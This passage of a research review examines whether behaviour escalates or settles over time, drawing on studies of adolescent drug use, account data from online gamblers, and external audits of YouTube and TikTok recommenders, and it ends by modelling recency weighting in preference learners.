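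Results from later ages are ambiguous in the same way. In *Changing Patterns of Recent Substance Use in Emerging Adulthood* (2026), people whose drug use had stayed low or fallen did as well on cognitive tests at 24 as people who hadn't used illicit drugs. Those whose cannabis use had increased scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on attention. Cannabis may have harmed their attention, or people with poorer attention may have been more likely to increase their use.

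Existing differences between people seem to explain much of who starts early, while feedback, where use makes people want more, becomes more plausible once use is heavy. Which explanation holds affects how risky it is for a preference learner to recommend strong material to someone for the first time. Each recommendation carries a risk if trying the material makes anyone want more, whereas if only people with certain traits progress, it is harmless for most viewers. Withholding it may then do little for the others, who would probably find the material elsewhere.

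### Predictors that a behaviour log leaves out

Most of the predictors in these studies come from tests, interviews and families. A record of clicks or viewing time doesn't contain a working-memory score, a family history of addiction or a scan of the prefrontal cortex. It also doesn't show whether a person feels worse than usual, which was the only factor in Folker and colleagues' study that rose and fell with the person's own use.

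*Parenting, Adolescent Sensation Seeking, and Subsequent Substance Use* (Kapetanovic, Zietz and colleagues, 2023) measured parenting at age 12, sensation seeking at 13 and substance use at 14 in 892 adolescents from eight cultural groups. Parenting was related to substance use both directly and through sensation seeking. The indirect link varied with the adolescent's temperament, which mothers described in a questionnaire.

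Schools that test pupils for drugs have a problem much like a platform's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center points out that a marijuana test detects light users as well as heavy ones, and that drinking goes undetected, although combining alcohol with another drug is the more worrying pattern. Romer instead recommends asking young people confidentially about their drug use and impulsiveness, and offering counselling to those who report both repeated use and poor control. A platform could ask similar questions, but teenagers might answer less honestly if they thought their answers would affect what they could watch.

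## What do full records of new gamblers show?

An online betting account records every stake from the day it opens, whereas researchers studying teenage drug use usually had only one survey a year. Stakes also measure intensity on a scale with no maximum, so they can show increases that a five-point rating of how graphic a video is would miss once it reached five. Because customers decide how much to stake, their choices depend less on what a recommender shows them, although betting companies do send promotions. Some customers later ban themselves from the site, a step called self-exclusion, which researchers treat as a sign that the gambling had become a problem.

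Causes are also easier to identify in betting records than in viewing records, because whether a bet at given odds wins is largely luck. If people stake more after losing than after winning, losing is probably the cause. That would be a form of state dependence, but it would work through lost money rather than a need for stronger excitement.

### Most new customers soon bet less

The online betting company bwin gave researchers the records of everyone who opened an account in February 2005. *Assessing the Playing Field* (LaBrie, LaPlante and colleagues, 2007) covers the first eight months of records for the 40,499 who bet on sports. People who bet before an event typically placed 2.5 bets of €4 every fourth day, kept this up for about four months and lost €33 in total. Many also placed live bets during a match, on things like who will win the next game of tennis. The median live bettor placed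 their last live bet about six weeks after their first.

LaPlante, Schumann and colleagues extended the period to 18 months in *Population trends in internet sports gambling* (2008), which followed 46,339 new customers. Across the whole group, participation, the number of bets and the size of stakes fell quickly. The researchers called this adaptation, meaning that people adjust to a new hazard, not that their enjoyment fades. But many of the most heavily involved bettors, especially those who bet live, kept up the high level they had reached soon after joining. Live bets are settled within minutes, so a customer can put any winnings straight into another bet.

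In *Population Trends in Gambling Behavior of Legalized Internet Gamblers* (2010), Lee, Kwon and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28,971 people who joined South Korea's only legal betting website in late 2007. The total number of bets fell steeply for the first 120 days after joining and more gently until about day 300. The pattern was similar for men, women and every age group. Betting rose again around the first and second anniversaries of joining, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the return of the sports season. A system that used data only from the weeks before an anniversary could easily misclassify this seasonal rise as a change in the customer.

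### Totals that fall because people leave

Lee and colleagues added up everyone's bets for each day since joining, and acknowledge that many members had probably tried the site once or twice out of curiosity. *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers* (Edson, Louderback and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common this is, using more than five years of later bwin records on 36,325 people who joined in February 2015. Only 13,146 of them (36%) bet in their first 30 days and in at least two other 30-day periods.

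So most trials of the site were short. But a fall in total stakes doesn't show that the people who stayed were cutting back. Suppose 100 people join a site and each stakes €20 a week. Every week a tenth of those remaining leave, and everyone who stays raises their stakes by 5%. After ten weeks, the remaining 35 people stake about €33 each, but the weekly total has fallen from €2,000 to about €1,140.

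The people who stay also tend to have had better results. LaBrie and colleagues found that bettors who lost a larger share of their stakes bet for a shorter time. The median customer who bet before events lost 29% of the money staked, compared with 9% among the 1% who staked the most. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who loses their only bet has lost 100%. But winners also have more money to bet with, so their stakes could rise even if their appetite for risk doesn't.

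### A high plateau and a continuing climb

The heavy bettors of the 2008 study mostly jumped to a high level and stayed there, which is a pattern of settling, though at an expensive level. If one customer stakes €600 every month and another stakes €40 in the first month and doubles it each month, then after four months the steady customer has staked €2,400 and the climbing one €600. The climbing customer stakes more per month from the fifth month on, but a system that ranked customers by their total so far would put the steady customer first until the seventh.

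A gambler whose betting has levelled off will still run out of money if they lose more than they can afford every month. Among live bettors, the 1% who staked the most staked a median total of €44,111 over eight months, compared with €61 for live bettors in general.

Deposit limits could also have flattened the heavy bettors' stakes. At the time, bwin customers could deposit no more than €1,000 in 24 hours or €5,000 in 30 days. But the heaviest live bettors had a median loss of about €2,000 over the whole eight months, so the cap probably held back few of them. The day after those eight months ended, bwin made it easy for customers to lower their own limits, so some of the later plateaus in the 18-month study may come from limits that bettors set for themselves.

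The jump itself may also be misleading, because someone who had been raising their stakes in betting shops for years could have joined bwin near the end of that increase.

*Overtime* (2024) separates the effect of heavy gambling from that of increasing gambling. It follows 32,262 people for two years after they joined a European betting site in February 2015, and identifies the most heavily involved from their first eight months. Those who placed the most bets or lost the most money were more likely than others to still be gambling there in months 9 to 24, and those who staked or lost the most were more likely to self-exclude. Customers whose betting frequency or average stake rose during the first eight months were also more likely to self-exclude, even after the analysis allowed for heavy involvement, so the increase gave some information about later trouble that heavy gambling alone did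 not.

*Overtime* (Nelson, 2023), a conference presentation of the same project, adds that among customers who continued gambling, those who were heavily involved were no more likely than others to increase or maintain their activity. This fits poorly with the lasting plateaus in the 2008 study. One likely reason is that any group selected for eight months of extreme activity will include people at a temporary peak, such as those on a lucky run or following a big tournament, whose betting will tend to fall afterwards.

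The link between rising stakes and self-exclusion suggests that a system meant to detect problems should track changes as well as totals. It doesn't establish escalation, since something like a pay rise could also have raised the stakes.

### New lottery players in France

Tracking individuals avoids some of the problems with totals. *Modeling Early Gambling Behavior Using Indicators from Online Lottery Gambling Tracking Data* (Challet-Bouju, Hardouin and colleagues, 2020) examined the first six months of gambling by 1,152 people who opened accounts with the French national lottery. The study divided this period into 12 fortnights and measured the amount staked, the number of days played, the number of different games and signs of chasing losses (gambling more to win back lost money). It counted a chasing episode when a player deposited money at least three times within 12 hours, or within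 an hour of placing a bet.

They first looked for typical paths in each measure and then grouped people whose combinations of paths were similar.

| Class | Share | Approximate number | Typical behaviour | Average result over six months | Self-excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 654 | low stakes, little or no chasing | lost €37 | none |
| 2 | 14.8% | 170 | steady medium to high stakes | won €161 | none |
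| 3 | 13.9% | 160 | mostly falling stakes | lost €81 | none |
| 4 | 9.7% | 112 | medium to very high stakes, more kinds of game | lost €190 | none |
| 5 | 4.8% | 55 | medium to very high stakes, most kinds of game, frequent chasing | lost €542 | 10.8% |

None of the seven paths for stakes rose. Three fell, accounting for 40% of players, and four were roughly flat. Even in the fifth class, about three quarters of people had flat stakes and the rest had falling ones. The highest path, which 3.2% of players followed, was already high at the start. The 1.9% who chased most also didn't work up to it over months, at least not on this site. They had about five episodes in their first fortnight, fewer than half as many by day 90, and three or four a fortnight by the end.

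That doesn't rule out escalation by a few gamblers. The highest "stable" path covered stakes of mainly €60 to €100 a fortnight, so someone could raise their stakes by two thirds and stay within that range. A handful of people with steeply rising stakes would also be too few to form a separate path. As with the drug-use classes, the boundaries between the groups may be partly artificial, and the self-exclusion figure for the fifth class is based on only six people.

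The most surprising result concerns the number of different games people played. About 15 players tried around 16 games in their first two weeks, and were down to one or two within four months. Nearly all of them belonged to the fifth class, which had the largest losses, even though their play looks like exploration that settles. This is partly because the number of games helped to define the classes. Still, trying many games at first and then settling on a few doesn't prove that the gambling was harmless.

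### Early signs of later trouble

Much of the research on early markers concerns live betting. *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems in an Australian Context* (Gainsbury, Abarbanel and Blaszczynski, 2020) describes work on bwin customers in their first month. Those who bet live often and intensively, and whose stakes varied widely, were more likely to report gambling problems when they later closed their accounts. Stakes can vary widely without steadily rising, as in the sequence €5, €80, €10, €60. Such variation may be a sign that the bettor is reacting to wins and losses.

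Some markers mean different things in light and heavy users. Whiteford, Hoon and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile regression analysis of in-play betting in a large online gambling dataset*, reanalysed bwin's 2005 records of 24,781 live bettors. They measured frequency as the share of days with a bet between a person's first and last live bets. Among people who placed up to 111 live bets, those who placed more had a lower frequency, but among heavier bettors, those who placed more had a higher one. The definition explains some of this, because anyone who bets on only one day has a frequency of 100%. A model trained mainly on light users could therefore be wrong about heavy ones.

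Chasing losses is the marker closest to escalation, since an earlier bet leads directly to a riskier one. Edson and colleagues looked for three forms of it after a losing bet: staking more, choosing longer odds and betting again sooner. They used data on self-exclusion to set cutoffs for high chasing and tested whether these predicted growing losses. Among sports bettors, the cutoffs for stakes and odds were the most promising predictors of growing monthly losses. When the outcome was instead the percentage change in losses from one month to the next, chasing generally had no significant effect or was linked to smaller increases. Results were similarly weak among 34,596 people who played fantasy sports for money on DraftKings.

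The team's earlier study of the bwin customers had found a link only for stake size, and it disappeared after they adjusted for factors such as average stake. Growing losses are also a noisy sign of trouble, because a bettor who staked the same amount every month would see losses trend upward about half the time by chance.

In *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods*, Edson, Tom and LaPlante (2026) then examined which losses people chase. They compared how 36,325 sports bettors reacted to their last bet with how they reacted to losses over a day, a week, a month and their whole history. Chasing the day's losses best predicted both growing losses and self-exclusion, though no version of the measure predicted the percentage change. A system that stored only monthly totals could not calculate this daily measure.

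A clear rise in stakes may come too late to serve as an early warning. Among 226 bwin customers who closed their accounts because of gambling problems, the average live stake rose from about €17 to €23 over their last three betting days. Matched customers who kept their accounts showed no clear trend. The customers with problems were also placing fewer bets and, if anything, choosing safer ones, so they would have seemed to be calming down if judged only by how many bets they placed. Counting back from closure may exaggerate the rise in stakes, though, because people are especially likely to quit after an unusually large loss.

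Models that combine many markers do better than guessing, but not by enough to identify individuals with confidence. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a 2026 plan for a review, cites two models by Auer and Griffiths that used casino players' account data to predict self-reported gambling problems. The models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen player with problems gets a higher risk score than one without, so guessing would score 0.5, and even the better model would put such a pair in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The same plan cites research in which the first seven days of play predicted later high-risk gambling, but that research used only account data, with no independent report of whether the players had problems.

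Some of what the models miss is probably not in the account records. Wirkus, Czernecka and colleagues (2024), in *Individual risk factors and prediction of gambling disorder in online sports bettors*, surveyed 607 German customers of the betting company Tipico and reached 325 of them again a year later. When they considered all the risk factors together, only acting without forethought and feeling helpless under stress still predicted gambling disorder. This resembles the Philadelphia finding that poor control distinguished the teenagers who progressed. But only about 9% of those invited took part, and people who answer a long survey about their gambling may differ from those who don't.

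### What self-exclusion misses

Self-exclusion is a convenient measure because the company records it automatically, but it is a poor substitute for a diagnosis because many people with problems presumably never exclude themselves. About 3% of the sports bettors in Edson and colleagues' 2025 study excluded themselves after their first month, and only 137 of the 34,596 fantasy sports players did.

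Some gamblers ban themselves from a site surprisingly soon after joining. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, examined 7,732 customers of the betting site Unibet who banned themselves for six months. Half had opened their accounts less than seven days before, and 19% had gambled there for less than 24 hours. These new customers can't have been escalating on Unibet for long. Some may have had problems on another site, while others may have wanted to close an account they didn't like.

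A study's sample can miss people who self-exclude soon after joining. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used two months of play at three European companies to predict who would self-exclude in the following month. It included only people who had gambled on at least three days in the second month, which was the median. That gives the model enough behaviour to work with, but it leaves out a customer who joins, plays for one evening and then self-excludes.

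Researchers also can't observe how banned players would have gambled without the ban. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* compared people who excluded themselves from a poker site with similar players who did not. The heaviest players who stayed also cut down, which is consistent with how often people recover from gambling disorder without treatment. Among the heaviest players, self-exclusion had a detectable effect on time spent but not on money spent. If researchers had followed only the people who excluded themselves, they would have attributed the whole decline to the ban, when part of it would have happened anyway.

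Researchers seldom use the better outcome measures available. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviews 56 articles and two major reports. It concludes that frequency, intensity, variable stakes and repeated deposits reliably distinguish levels of risk, but relatively few studies checked the account data against gamblers' own reports. The 2026 review *Online Gambling Detection Systems* also finds that models for detecting harm are tested against substitutes for a clinical diagnosis.

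### One company's part of the picture

Gambling companies supplied the account records in these studies and sometimes paid for the research. Bwin was the main funder of LaBrie and colleagues' study, and its later owner, Entain, was the main funder of Nelson's. Sports Toto Online provided the Korean data. Catania, who co-wrote both the Unibet study and the 2023 review, worked for Kindred, the company behind Unibet. These ties don't make the recorded bets wrong, but companies benefit from the message that most customers soon cut down, and they decide which records outsiders can see. Delfabbro and colleagues point out that many of the papers come from the same company and the same researchers, so findings that agree may describe largely the same customers.

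A company's records are complete only for its own site. LaBrie and colleagues note that bettors can easily hold several accounts and move between them in search of better odds. If a customer moves to another site and triples their stakes there, the first company's log shows only a trial that ended. Having one legal provider, as in South Korea, doesn't solve this, because people can also use illegal sites. *Online Problem Gambling*, which compares models for casino players and sports bettors, notes that several people may also share an account, so a jump in stakes could mean only that someone else has logged in.

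In financial records from American households, by contrast, the average bettor transferred steadily more money to betting companies after states began legalising online sports betting in 2018. Many of these bettors were not beginners. They were much more likely than other people to have gambled before, and four times as likely to have played the lottery. Their rising transfers may reflect their earlier gambling, the rapid growth of a new market, or spending across several companies that a single site's log would have missed.

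## What have audits of recommenders found about drift and escalation?

People on YouTube or TikTok mostly choose from videos the platform shows them. If their viewing becomes more extreme, the platform may have started offering more extreme videos, or they may have started choosing them. Auditors try to separate these explanations by testing from outside the platform what its recommender shows. Most early audits tested whether YouTube leads people towards extreme politics. Many recent ones examine TikTok, whose "For You" feed picks nearly every video for the user.

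### Who chooses and who fills the page

The most common audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that follow a fixed rule, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. Because the rule never changes, any change in the recommendations must come from the platform. Panels of real users record what people watch over many months, but usually not what the platform offered them.

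In a counterfactual bot audit, two bots copy a real person's viewing history, then one follows only the recommendations while the other keeps copying the person. In a randomised feed experiment, real people choose from recommendations that the researchers control.

| Design | Who chooses the videos | Who fills the page |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | a fixed rule | the platform |
| Panel of real users | the person | the platform |
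| Counterfactual bots | a copied history, then a fixed rule | the platform |
| Randomised feed | the person | the researchers |

To detect escalation, researchers have to observe what a person chooses and prevent that person's earlier choices from determining what they are shown, and only the randomised experiments do both.

### Following YouTube's links

The first YouTube audits followed recommendation links from one video or channel to the next, using accounts with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) summarises two of them. Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 5% of the paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev found that 16% did, with 11% leading to the left and 5% to the right.

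*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most of the studies it covered ignored personalisation. An account without a history gets recommendations that aren't tailored to a particular viewer, so these studies could have missed any drift that begins only once the system has data on what a viewer likes.

Haroon and colleagues gave their accounts a history. They trained 100,000 of them, each on 100 political videos of one leaning, from left to right in five steps. Each account then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. To score a video, they looked at which well-known partisan figures its sharers followed on Twitter. If C is the number of conservative figures and L the number of liberal ones,

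slant = (C − L)/(C + L)

A score of +1 means the sharers followed only conservatives. As the right-wing accounts moved along the trail, the average slant of the right-wing videos they encountered rose from 0.78 to 0.83. For left-wing accounts and videos, the average went from −0.80 to −0.86. The three groups in between showed no such progression.

Haroon and colleagues describe this as increasingly radical content, but the change is small. By the formula, it corresponds to a rise from 89% to about 91.5% in the conservative share of the figures that sharers followed. The measure also describes a video's audience, which can become more one-sided without the video being more extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that the published version of the audit called the increase "substantively small".

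Whether these accounts drifted towards extremes depends on what their recommendations are compared with. The trails started from an even mix of all five leanings, so 20% of the starting videos were right-wing. By the twentieth step, right-wing accounts were getting 1.37 times as many, or about 27%, a clear push to the right from the starting mix. But during training these accounts had watched only right-wing videos, all with a slant of at least 0.6, and the median slant on their homepages was 0.29. YouTube recommended videos from their side of politics, but mostly milder ones than they had been watching.

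### What real viewers watched

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises panel studies that followed people for many months. On average, viewing of radical content didn't increase over time or as sessions got longer. People who watched it on YouTube also tended to read or watch similar material on other sites, which suggests that they were already interested in it when they came to YouTube.

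In one of these panels, which covered more than 300,000 people, Haroon and colleagues report that about 40% of views of extreme videos came from recommendations, mostly those shown next to another video. In a panel of 915 people, Chen and colleagues found that 9.2% watched at least one video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that people followed led to such a video. Liu and colleagues add that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers, though a recommendation could have first introduced them to the channel.

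As in the Croatian study of pornography use, the average could hide a few people who were escalating. Only about 84 people in the smaller panel had watched an extreme channel. The panels are therefore evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalises its users in general, but much weaker evidence about whether it radicalises a susceptible minority.

They also can't show what people would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. The average could stay flat even if the recommender pushes people towards extremes, as long as most of them resist.

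### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their counterfactual bots to deal with this problem. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two histories were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right material. Histories with that much far-right material made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have included hardly any.

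For each real person's viewing history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same data on each bot. One bot then watched the 60 videos the person had watched next. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from the top 30 recommendations there, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, the three bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the first 60. Partisanship has a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos, so twenty more far-right videos would widen the gap by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap hardly changed over the next 60 videos.

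This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube, as it worked in early 2023, pushed passive viewers towards the far right. It is weaker evidence that the recommender plays no part in what partisan viewers watch. Suppose a homepage offers 15 videos, three of them far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video one time in five, while a person who always picks far-right videos will watch only those. That person's viewing is more partisan than the page as a whole, but the recommender still supplied every video they watched. The experiment doesn't show what they would have watched if the page had offered no far-right videos.

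Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos close together. Such a burst could be temporary exploration or the start of escalation. These people then watched more partisan material than their bots did, and the gap was wider after longer bursts. The researchers conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's preferences, rather than prompting YouTube to recommend more of the same.

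The result shows that the change occurred in the person, but not why. The burst of viewing may have revealed an interest that was already growing, or the videos may have created one. A bot can't distinguish these explanations, because it watched the same burst and has no preferences for the videos to change.

### Giving real people different recommendations

Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and controlled which videos it recommended. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants saw a starting video, chose the next from four recommendations, and repeated this until they had been through five videos. Some participants got three recommendations out of four on the same side as the video they had just seen, while others always got two from each side.

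Conservatives who got the slanted recommendations chose to watch liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced recommendations, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the mix on offer had changed.

One comparison comes close to testing for state dependence. The researchers randomly gave political moderates a liberal or a conservative starting video. With slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal ones. With balanced recommendations, the starting video made no detectable difference to later choices. So the first video affected what people watched next by changing what was recommended, and there was no sign that it made them want more of the same. However, this was one video on a familiar political issue, and a taste for graphic violence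 could develop differently.

The effects on opinions were mostly too small to detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05, each in only one of the three studies. The studies could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. If 2% of participants had moved by 0.3 and nobody else had changed, the average shift would have been 0.006, and the researchers would have missed it.

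The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" idea more directly. It gave 1,032 people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and found no difference in opinion between the two groups afterwards. But the participants couldn't choose what to watch, so the study doesn't show whether the more extreme series left them wanting more extreme videos, which could happen even if their views on the minimum wage stayed the same.

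The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long for a media experiment but very short compared with months of daily viewing. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups. They cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

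Other experiments suggest that the ranking rule matters. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a model of this feedback on hundreds of people, with rankings that changed as participants responded. Its conclusion, as the title indicates, is less reassuring than the one reached by Liu and colleagues, who based video recommendations on the last video rather than on other participants' clicks.

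### How fast a feed narrows

A recommender can respond to a new interest long before anyone could know whether it will last. In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023) had new accounts watch 20 videos in a row from a popular children's channel. Before they started, 93.7% of the videos on their homepages were not for children. This share fell to 41.5%, mostly within the first three videos, or about 15 minutes of viewing, and later videos made little difference.

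In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots for about a week each in the summer of 2024. Each bot was set up to engage with videos about gaming, food or both. The bots waited for matching videos to appear in the feed, then liked and rewatched them and followed their creators. The feed began to favour gaming after about 66 videos on average and food after about 140.

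Most bots reached that point within 200 videos, which Baumann and colleagues equate to an hour and a half of browsing. Someone who used TikTok for half an hour a day would reach it on the third day. By then, a person trying out a new subject might not yet know whether they liked it.

The feeds narrowed only partly. Over the whole week, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming bots were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food bots were about food. But the more a feed favoured a bot's interest, the less varied the hashtags the bot saw, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. A week was too short to tell whether the narrowing would stop, continue or come and go.

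These bots engaged far more than most curious people do. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used a weaker signal. Their accounts searched for a subject, watched 25 of the results, and then watched any video on that subject in the feed and skipped the rest. They didn't like anything or follow anyone. Even so, an account that did this for sports betting got 89 betting videos among the next 200, compared with three for an account that skipped everything.

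All of these figures measure how much of a feed one subject takes up. They show that the system offers a narrower range of subjects, which can happen without any rise in intensity, since eighty-nine betting videos could all be equally tame.

### Whether it widens again

When a user stops exploring a topic, the feed should stop recommending it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this on YouTube with bots that watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within roughly 30 more videos, the recommendations beside each video resembled those shown to centrists. The homepage took longer to adjust and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

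The homepage took even longer to adjust when bots had a longer viewing history. Bots that had watched 120 far-right videos before switching got partisan homepages for longer than those that had watched 30, though the recommendations beside each video adjusted equally fast for both groups. However, the bots did months of viewing in two or three days, and YouTube might treat a more gradual change differently.

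Kaplan and colleagues studied recovery on TikTok by copying their accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok as an account watched its feed, then resent it from new accounts, which received similar recommendations. This let them try different behaviour from the same starting point, which can't be done with a person.

In a test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos in the feeds of copied accounts that kept watching them. The share was 16% for copies that skipped every video and 4.75% for copies that marked cooking videos as "Not Interested". The latter was not detectably different from the share for an account with no interest in cooking. The "Not Interested" button worked well, but users have to find it in the share menu or press and hold on a video.

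Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for each of three subjects. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five. Some of the copied accounts then started watching videos on the subject again. The researchers counted a relapse when one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the subject than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

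| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs per subject are too few to establish that TikTok handles betting differently from cooking. "Relapse" here also describes the feed, since the researchers told the accounts to start watching again. TikTok gets the same signal from someone who goes back to cooking videos every few months as from someone who lapses while trying to stay away from gambling. A feed that responds quickly is useful to the first person, but it could turn the second person's lapse into an evening of betting videos.

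Real feeds may widen faster than these did, because the accounts that rejected a subject never took up another. A person who is bored with cooking will usually find something else to watch, and the new interest will replace the old one.

### When the platform causes the rise or the fall

Some audits found large changes in what a feed offered even though the accounts followed the same rule throughout. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days. In one part of the study, 32 accounts each began by watching 25 videos on one of four divisive subjects. After that, they watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their subject and their side of the argument, as well as any cooking videos that appeared.

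What happened next depended heavily on the subject. Each had eight accounts, and over 15 days those eight encountered these numbers of videos on it:

- climate change: 6
- vaccines: 126
- the flat-earth theory: 735
- US politics: 5,117

Cooking videos took over the feeds for the first three subjects. In the politics feeds, cooking made up about a quarter of the videos, and the balance between cooking and politics stayed stable. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because vaccines and US politics are both very popular on TikTok.

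The vaccine accounts would have watched every vaccine video on their side that TikTok gave them, so their viewing fell because TikTok showed them fewer. This fall doesn't count as settling, because the definition excludes outside restraint. But in the viewing records it looks like an interest that came and went, and a preference learner trained on those records couldn't distinguish it from settling. The learner might even treat a drop caused by its own recommendations as evidence that the user had lost interest.

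In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created new accounts every week for 27 weeks before the presidential election. In 323 week-long runs, each account with a political leaning watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party on the first day, then watched its feed for six days. Political content in the feed jumped after the first day and gradually declined, but it stayed well above the level for accounts with no political history.

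From one week to the next, however, the feeds became more partisan. Accounts created in October got more material favourable to their own party than those created in May, although both had started with videos from the same creators. No account lasted longer than a week, so the rise can't have come from a user's growing interest in partisan videos or from a long viewing history. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the approaching election may have changed what other users wanted, or that something changed on the platform. A real person who used TikTok throughout those months could have watched more and more partisan videos without any change in taste.

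Platforms also change their systems, which limits how long any finding holds. YouTube made substantial changes in 2019 and claimed that they cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The studies by Hosseinmardi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues came later, so they can't refute claims about how YouTube worked in 2018. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the old version to check. TikTok findings may go out of date even faster. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and concluded that they reproduce poorly and stay valid only briefly.

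### Following real people on TikTok

Researchers can learn more about real users by asking them to donate their data. European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and TikTok's copy includes the videos they watched and when they started each one. TikTok's feed plays one video at a time, so this history is probably closer to a record of what the system offered than a YouTube viewing history is.

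Donated viewing histories have serious gaps. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about signs of addiction and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. It then offered them $5 to donate their viewing histories. Of the 430 who signed up, 203 did not donate, probably because of privacy concerns. People worried about what their history reveals may well be the ones whose viewing has become more extreme.

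TikTok also provides only the last 180 days of data, which may miss the start of a long-standing user's escalation. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, an article on eating disorders, describes a study that used a month of participants' own TikTok data, and suggests collecting such data from people who are new to the app. This would record their use from the start, like following bwin's new customers from their first bet.

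To study drift, researchers need a long record and a way to connect changes in the person with changes in the feed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that earlier work on TikTok had not linked how users develop over time to the recommendations they get. Pecher and colleagues say that measuring long-term drift would take an audit lasting months.

### Why a bot cannot escalate

Even a scripted audit that ran for years could not find escalation as defined here, because a script has no preferences. It can't get bored with mild videos, get used to violent ones, or stop out of disgust. A researcher could program a bot to behave like the chasing viewer in the earlier model and always pick something slightly stronger than its last video. That would show how strong the videos can get for such a viewer on the platform, but the bot would pick stronger videos only because it was programmed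 to.

A feed that offers stronger videos every week doesn't show that people's appetites grow, because someone who watches true crime might ignore the strongest ones. A steady feed doesn't show that appetites stay the same either, since that person could search for stronger videos or find them on another site.

Scripted accounts can still help interpret her log by showing what would have happened to a viewer who never changed. Suppose a bot shares her first week's history and then picks at random from whatever the platform recommends. Over five weeks, the average intensity of its videos rises from 1.3 to 2.5, while hers rises from 1.3 to 4.2. The platform's recommendations could then account for a rise to about 2.5, but her own choices must have contributed to the rest. The comparison can't show whether she was finding videos she would have liked from the start or developing a taste for them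 as she watched.

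## How do current preference learners treat a burst of new behaviour?

The audits measured how feeds respond to new behaviour, but from outside the system. Inside a typical recommender, a burst of new viewing changes the user's profile, the profile changes the next page, and whatever the user picks from that page becomes new data. How much the burst matters depends largely on how quickly the system discounts old behaviour (recency weighting).

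### One week of true crime

In the simplest version, the weight of each video in the profile is

weight = 2^(−age/h)

where h is the half-life. If h is 7 days, a video from a week ago counts half as much as one from today.

Suppose a man who has never watched true crime watches nothing else for a week. He watches the same number of videos every day, and his profile is the weighted share of each subject in his history.

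| Half-life | True crime in his profile after the trial week | Four weeks later, if he watches no more of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 0% |
| 7 days | 50% | 3% |
| 30 days | 15% | 8% |
| 90 days | 5% | 4% |

If he watches his usual amount during the trial, it makes up more than half of the profile only when the half-life is shorter than the trial. If he watches twice as much as usual that week, any half-life under 12 days is enough. A long half-life makes the profile slow to reflect the trial, but also slow to drop it afterwards. Four weeks after the trial, the 30-day profile contains more true crime than the 7-day one.

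The last column assumes that he avoids true crime no matter what his page shows. Now suppose the half-life is 7 days and the system updates his page once a week, giving true crime the same share of the page as it has in his profile at that moment. The outcome then depends on how he chooses from that page.

| How he chooses after the trial | Profile at the end of the trial | 1 week later | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
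|---|---|---|---|---|---|
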